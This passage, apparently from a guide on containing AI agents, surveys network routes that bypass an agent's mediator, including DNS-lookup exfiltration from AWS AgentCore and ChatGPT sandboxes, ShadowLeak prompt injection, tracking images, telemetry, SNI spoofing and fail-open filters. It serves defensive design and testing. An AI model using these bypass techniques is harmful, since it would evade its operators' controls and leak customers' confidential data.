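The support agent's emails would lose much of their usefulness if reduced to a few permitted values. The company could let the model choose a template and have code fill in the amount and date, which can work well for routine messages. In a 50-scenario test by Xu and colleagues, the agents completed all of the tasks when code assembled the messages from permitted fields, but 64% when the model wrote its own messages, because it made formatting and copying mistakes. But a customer who complains about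 a late refund and a faulty modem in the same email might get an answer about only one of them.

The company could instead keep the email as free text and limit the information given to the model that writes it. One model would read the full record and choose a reason for the delay, such as `further_checks`, from a fixed list. A second model would write the email from that reason, the customer's own message and the parts of the record that the customer may read. It couldn't reveal details of the fraud review because it would never receive them. It would also need no access to other customers' records, and code would set the recipient.

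The reason itself could still reveal that an account is under review. If the first model chooses `further_checks` mainly for such accounts, customers may work out what it means, so the company would also have to use the same wording for ordinary delays. The ticket comment would need a separate writer, because the contractors are not allowed to read everything the customer can.

Some emails have to mention restricted facts. For example, a customer whose account the company has suspended for suspected fraud needs some explanation, and how much to reveal depends on the case. A person should probably approve those emails, and the approval screen has to show the exact call that the mediator will send. A screen built only from the approved schema would leave out an undeclared field, so the person would approve a message without seeing all of it.

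## Network paths that avoid the checks

Premise 1 of the containment argument is that every outgoing path passes through the mediator. A bypass path lets data leave the pipeline without passing through the mediator, so whether a route is a bypass depends on which mediator is meant. If a script in the support agent's sandbox downloads a package, the download bypasses a mediator that inspects tool calls, but not a firewall around the sandbox. A company that claims to check all its agent's traffic therefore has to say where it checks.

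### Four positions for a mediator

| Position | What the mediator can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call layer | The tool's name and arguments, before encryption | Prompts, logs, connections from sandboxed code, and anything a tool server sends onward |
| Proxy named in the programs' settings | Host names, and contents if it decrypts them | Programs that ignore the setting, and most traffic other than web requests |
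| Operating system | Every connection from the processes it restricts | Other processes, other machines, and usually host names |
| Cloud network | Connections that cross the edge of the private network | Components outside that network, and often name lookups |

A mediator in the tool-call layer has the most information, which may include which customer the agent is helping and the contents of an email. But it runs only when the harness calls it, so it misses connections that sandboxed code opens directly.

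A proxy catches some of those connections. The operator puts the proxy's address in an environment setting, and programs that respect the setting send their web requests there. Barking Iguana's *How to Allowlist Egress by Hostname* points out that this depends on configuring each client. A program that ignores the setting connects directly unless something at a lower level blocks the connection.

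The operating system handles every connection a program opens, so a program can't escape the system's rules by ignoring a setting. These rules usually work with numeric addresses, so an operator who wants to approve hosts by name needs another component. They also apply only to the processes the operator has restricted. A tool server that runs outside the sandbox on the same machine may have no restrictions.

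Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers can put their rented computers in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network whose routes they control, and send outgoing traffic from many machines through a firewall at its edge. On its security blog, AWS argues that the allowlist that stops a hijacked server will also stop a hijacked agent. That is true only if the agent's traffic goes through the firewall. Even then, according to AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), the firewall's domain rules apply by default only to traffic from the VPC where the firewall sits. If a company routes several VPCs through one firewall, traffic from the others avoids domain filtering until somebody adds their address ranges.

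Name lookups are a larger exception. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* explains that the firewall and the VPC's other traffic filters don't apply to lookups sent to Amazon's own resolver, which machines in a VPC use by default.

### Why a name lookup is a message

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses. A lookup works as follows.

1. A program asks a resolver for the address of a host.
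2. If the resolver has no stored answer, it finds out which name servers are responsible for the domain and sends them the full host name.
3. Those name servers, which the domain's owner runs or pays somebody else to run, return an answer.
4. The program tries to connect to the address in the answer.

A firewall that blocks outside connections acts at step 4, but the domain's owner has already received the name at step 2. Owners can create as many names under their domain as they like, so the first part of a name can be any text of up to 63 characters, enough for three 16-digit account numbers. The answer can carry information too, so an outsider can use it to send instructions back.

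The program itself contacts only the resolver, which is in effect a relay that operators seldom think of as a destination.

### The AgentCore sandbox

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents, and its Code Interpreter executes model-written code. AWS originally described the interpreter's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access." BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that code in this mode could look up any public domain name. When the researchers tried to contact their own server from the sandbox, the connection failed, but the DNS lookup had already reached them. They then used DNS lookups and responses as a two-way channel to run commands and read confidential test files from S3, Amazon's storage service.

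Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same gap independently. Unit 42 suggests in its report that the gap arose because the sandbox needed a resolver to find S3 by name, and the resolver answered for every other name as well. The team started investigating because of a web address inside the sandbox that AWS's own software used to upload service logs to S3.

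The description of the sandbox made the gap more dangerous because, as Unit 42 notes, customers who trust a sandbox tend to give it permissions they would never give a machine on the open internet. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every password or key in its secrets store.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had rolled it back by November 17, and on December 23 it said it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10, but said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that Sandbox mode allowed lookups to support S3. It advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to their own private network. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026,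 and AWS closed the gap on April 15.

Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same test code in each network mode on April 26.

| Network mode | Could it look up outside names? | Could it connect to outside hosts? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | No | Only to S3 |
| VPC without a DNS filter | Yes | No |
| VPC with a DNS filter | No | No |

These results match BeyondTrust's account that Sandbox mode no longer leaks lookups. Gebala dates the fix before Unit 42's publication on April 7, a week earlier than BeyondTrust does, but a test on April 26 can't show which date is right. Gebala also tested only whether names resolved and didn't send any data out through lookups.

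The third row matters most for current users. The private network had no route to the internet, and every attempt to connect to an outside host failed, but Amazon's resolver still resolved outside names. Unit 42 reports that AWS recommends adding its DNS filter, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, to VPC mode. A customer who moved to VPC mode for complete isolation but didn't add the filter would still have had this gap, which Sandbox mode no longer has.

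An automated check might not catch this mistake. AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes even without the filter.

AWS's *Resource management* confirms that sandbox mode can still reach S3, where outsiders can also rent buckets. Gebala suggests that an attacker could have the interpreter copy data to their own bucket if the interpreter's permissions allowed it, although he didn't test this. Narrower permissions would prevent this, but a DNS filter would not.

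### The same gap in ChatGPT

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found a similar flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from it, but DNS lookups still worked. In a demonstration, a user uploaded lab results to a customised version of ChatGPT posing as a doctor, and the patient's name and the model's assessment reached the researchers' server.

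ChatGPT normally shows users what it is about to send to an outside service and asks for their approval, but no approval request appeared here. Check Point Research explains that the model operated as if its code environment couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. Operators can't rely on a model's account of where data went, even when the model isn't being deceptive, because it may have less information about the network than the attacker.

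OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the problem maliciously.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

Controls on a sandbox apply to the code inside it. Tool servers usually run elsewhere, often as ordinary programs with full network access, because they need to connect to email services, databases and websites that the sandboxed code should not reach.

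Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, studied what happens when a tool's own server makes web requests that a model has composed. They built a test application and tried to manipulate seven models into requesting addresses the developer never intended. The models differed a lot in how often they complied. The weakness was in the application, which carried out whatever request it received, so switching to a more resistant model would reduce the risk without removing the flaw.

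When a tool makes a network request, the request leaves from the tool server's machine. If the support agent had a tool for opening links in customers' messages, a sandbox with no network connection would not limit that tool's requests. The tool-call mediator could check the link's address, but the tool might then follow a redirect to an address the mediator never checked.

Even careful designs leave some components outside the network checks. AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation for a sample coding agent, puts the agent in a private network with a DNS filter. The functions that receive users' requests and start the agent run outside that network, because moving them inside would add cost and slow them down. This may be a reasonable choice, but the filter doesn't apply to anything those functions send.

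### Images and previews on the reader's device

An agent can cause another machine to make a network request. If the support agent's email contains an image, the customer's mail program may fetch it from the address in the email. As in EchoLeak, that address can contain confidential data. The request to the image's host starts on the customer's phone, so the company's network carries only the email. Some mail services fetch images through their own servers, which hides the customer's location, but the host still receives the image's full address.

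This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the company's email template includes a small image from a marketing firm, with the customer's account number in the image's URL so the firm can track who opens the message. The firm then learns that a particular customer received an email about a refund, even though the firm isn't on any allowlist.

Link previews carry the same risk outside the ticket system, for example when a contractor pastes a link from a ticket into a chat program that previews it.

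The company's last chance to check these requests is before it sends the text. The tool-call mediator can remove images and refuse links to unknown hosts. A browser policy can also limit which images load on the company's own web pages, but the company has no such control over a customer's mail program. Sending emails as plain text would avoid the image problem but remove the company's logo and layout.

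### Telemetry

Telemetry is data that software sends out about its own operation, such as logs, traces and crash reports. Developers usually add a library inside the harness that sends this data straight to a logging service, bypassing the tool-call mediator. A network firewall has to allow the logging service's host. The firewall can check where the logs go, but it can't check whether they contain a customer's payment history unless it decrypts the connection.

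The AWS sample sends its logs and traces to the logging services over private connections on Amazon's network instead of the internet, but Amazon still receives them. It also keeps a record of every DNS lookup for 30 days. These records would help an investigator find a leak through DNS, but they would also contain a second copy of whatever leaked, so the company should restrict who can read them.

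To reduce what telemetry can leak, the harness can remove confidential fields before it passes anything to the logging library. This will make some failures harder to diagnose.

### Requests from a provider's cloud

Some agents run entirely on their provider's machines, where the customer has no network controls. ShadowLeak, an attack that Radware disclosed in September 2025, targeted one such agent, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Deep Research can read a user's Gmail account and browse the web to prepare a report. Hidden instructions in an email led it to collect personal details from the inbox and open a web address that contained those details. OpenAI's servers made that request, so the data went from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker without crossing the user's employer's network. The employer's firewall could have recorded at most that an employee was using ChatGPT.

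The final step of EchoLeak began in the employee's browser, where a browser policy could apply, but an employer with a perfect firewall and browser policy could still have lost data to ShadowLeak. Only OpenAI could fix that flaw, and it did so before Radware published it. A customer's main protection is to decide beforehand which mailboxes and documents such a feature may read.

The support agent's model provider may offer web search or code execution on its own servers. If the harness turns on either feature, the provider's cloud can make requests that don't pass through the internet provider's firewall. The company could leave both features off and run its own search tool inside its private network. This would take more work, but the company's rules would apply to the requests again.

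### Filters that rely on an announced name

Many firewalls, including Vercel's by default, filter encrypted connections using only the host name announced at the start, called the Server Name Indication (SNI). The program chooses both this name and the numeric address it connects to, and the two need not match. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* states that domain rules use the announced name and not the address. A hostile program could therefore get a connection through the firewall by announcing an approved host while connecting to a different machine.

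A DNS filter makes it harder for a program to get past the firewall by giving a false name, because the program can't look up the address of an unapproved host. Classmethod tested the filter and firewall together, allowing lookups only for two approved domains. A program that already has the numeric address needs no lookup, so it can still avoid the DNS filter and give the firewall a false name.

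AWS has since added a stricter check, which compares the connection's destination with the resolver's past answers. An allowlist needs both this check and the check on announced names, because the new check alone permits matching traffic but doesn't block the rest. With both, the firewall admits a connection only if the announced name is on the list and the resolver returned the destination address for that name. The new check may still do little against sites that share an address with an approved host, as many sites on the same delivery network do.

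A proxy can avoid the mismatch by looking up the approved name and choosing the address itself, instead of letting the program choose it. AWS (2025) released a preview of a managed proxy meant to protect against false names.

The firewall receives the announced name only after the program has opened a basic connection to the destination. AWS acknowledges in a security blog post that an attacker might get data out in the short period before the name is checked. It offers a feature called session holding, which keeps the connection from reaching the destination until the firewall has checked the name.

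Newer browsers can encrypt the announced name as well, using Encrypted Client Hello. The firewall then has nothing to compare with its list. AWS says in a post about web filtering for schools that its firewall resets such connections, so some legitimate sites will fail to load. But a filter that allowed connections it couldn't read would be easy to bypass.

### Denying traffic by default

The most effective fix for most of these routes is to deny all network access below the application, then allow only the few connections the task requires. A program that ignores its proxy settings then has no other route out. In Gebala's VPC test, the interpreter's direct connections to outside hosts failed because they had no route, so no filter had to recognise them as harmful.

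A default-deny network policy has to cover DNS lookups. Gebala added a DNS filter that allowed Amazon's domains and refused all others, then repeated the test with nothing else changed. Outside names stopped resolving, and Amazon's services still worked. The filter costs only $0.60 per million lookups.

According to AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works*, this filter covers only lookups that go through Amazon's resolver, checks only the domain name, and doesn't filter other kinds of traffic. A program can avoid it by contacting a different resolver, including one that accepts lookups inside encrypted web traffic, so the network has to block those resolvers too. AWS also sells rules that detect suspicious patterns of lookups. An allowlist seems safer for confidential data, because a single lookup can carry an account number without forming much of a pattern. A sandbox that sends everything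 through a proxy doesn't need a resolver, since the proxy can look up the approved names itself.

In the AWS sample, only the DNS layer denies by default. Its filter can refuse unapproved host names, but the network rules allow HTTPS connections to any IP address. AWS considers this acceptable if the concern is a confused agent, which would use host names, but not if it is a sophisticated adversary. Prompt injection makes the two cases harder to separate, because planted text can give a confused agent an IP address as easily as a host name. AWS estimates that a firewall to close the gap would cost about $274 a month for each endpoint, compared with about $150 for all the sample's other network protections.

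The sample also starts in an observation mode that logs unapproved lookups without blocking them. AWS suggests studying one or two weeks of real traffic before enforcing the list. This avoids breaking the agent on its first day, but the filter won't stop any leaks until someone changes the setting.

### Rules for each component

Tool servers need default denial as much as the sandbox does, but each component should have its own allowlist. The email tool server needs to reach the email service, the harness needs to reach the model provider, and the script that adds up payments needs no network access. If all three shared one allowlist, the script could contact both the email service and the model provider.

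In the AWS sample, a developer can list extra domains for one code repository, but the system merges every repository's list into a single policy for the whole network. A domain that one team approved for its own agent therefore becomes reachable from every other agent on the network. Separate networks, or separate machines with their own rules, would fix this, but the company would have more configurations to maintain and more places to make a mistake.

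### When the mediator fails

Every mediator sometimes crashes or becomes unreachable, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens to traffic during an outage. A system that fails closed blocks traffic it can't check, while one that fails open lets it through. AWS's *DNS Firewall VPC configuration* says the filter fails closed by default, which favours security over availability.

The AWS sample changes that default to fail open, so lookups go through unchecked while the filter is down. Its agents can work for up to eight hours, and a filter outage could otherwise ruin a whole session. This might be a good tradeoff for a coding agent with nothing confidential. But an agent that holds customer records could leak data during even a brief outage, because one lookup takes a fraction of a second.

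The support agent can fail closed without much disruption. If the mediator is down, the harness can queue emails and ticket updates until the mediator recovers, and most customers won't notice a ten-minute delay. The company should also check that its programs don't fail open. Some software connects directly when it can't reach its proxy, and only blocking those connections at a lower level will stop that.

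### The support agent's routes

Suppose the internet provider moves the harness, the sandbox and its own email tool server into a private network that denies traffic by default. The table lists the routes described so far and the last control the company has over each.

| Route | Where it starts | The company's last control |
|---|---|---|
| Email or ticket update | Harness | The mediator that checks the tool call |
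| Onward traffic from the email tool server | Tool server | Firewall rules for that server |
| Connections from a script | Sandbox | No network connection for the sandbox |
| Name lookups | Any machine in the network | The DNS filter |
| Prompts to the model provider | Harness | Leaving fields out of the prompt |
| Logs and traces | Harness and tool server | Removing fields before logging |
| Images in an email | The customer's mail program | The check on the email's text |
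| Link previews in a ticket | The vendor's server or a contractor's device | The check on the comment's text |
| Web search by the model provider | The provider's cloud | Leaving the feature off |

No single mediator covers all the routes listed. Firewall and DNS rules handle the second, third and fourth well. The others require decisions that a firewall can't make, about content or about which features to use.

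The company can test each row by planting a harmless marker in a fake customer record and trying to get it out. The test needs an observer outside the network. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the connection attempt returned an error inside the sandbox, so someone watching only from there would have concluded that the isolation worked.

Passing every test would show only that these nine routes were closed on the day of the test, while Premise 1 covers every path, including unlisted ones. AWS built and documented the AgentCore sandbox, yet outside researchers had to point out that lookups left it. The inventory used for the tests can also be incomplete. Gebala noticed that the service's list of interpreters omitted AWS's built-in Code Interpreter, so a script that relied on the list would never have tested it.

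A simpler design gives better evidence than more tests. If the sandbox is a virtual machine with no network device, and its only link to the outside is a channel the harness uses to pass files and results, the company no longer has to think of every protocol a program might use. It still has to trust the software that isolates the virtual machine and check what comes back through the channel. This design works for the payment script but not for the harness, which needs the network to do its job.

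Test results also go out of date. A company that checked AgentCore's Sandbox mode in early November 2025, while AWS's first fix was in place, might have found the lookups blocked and recorded the route as closed. By November 17 AWS had rolled back the fix, which reopened the route without any change by the company.
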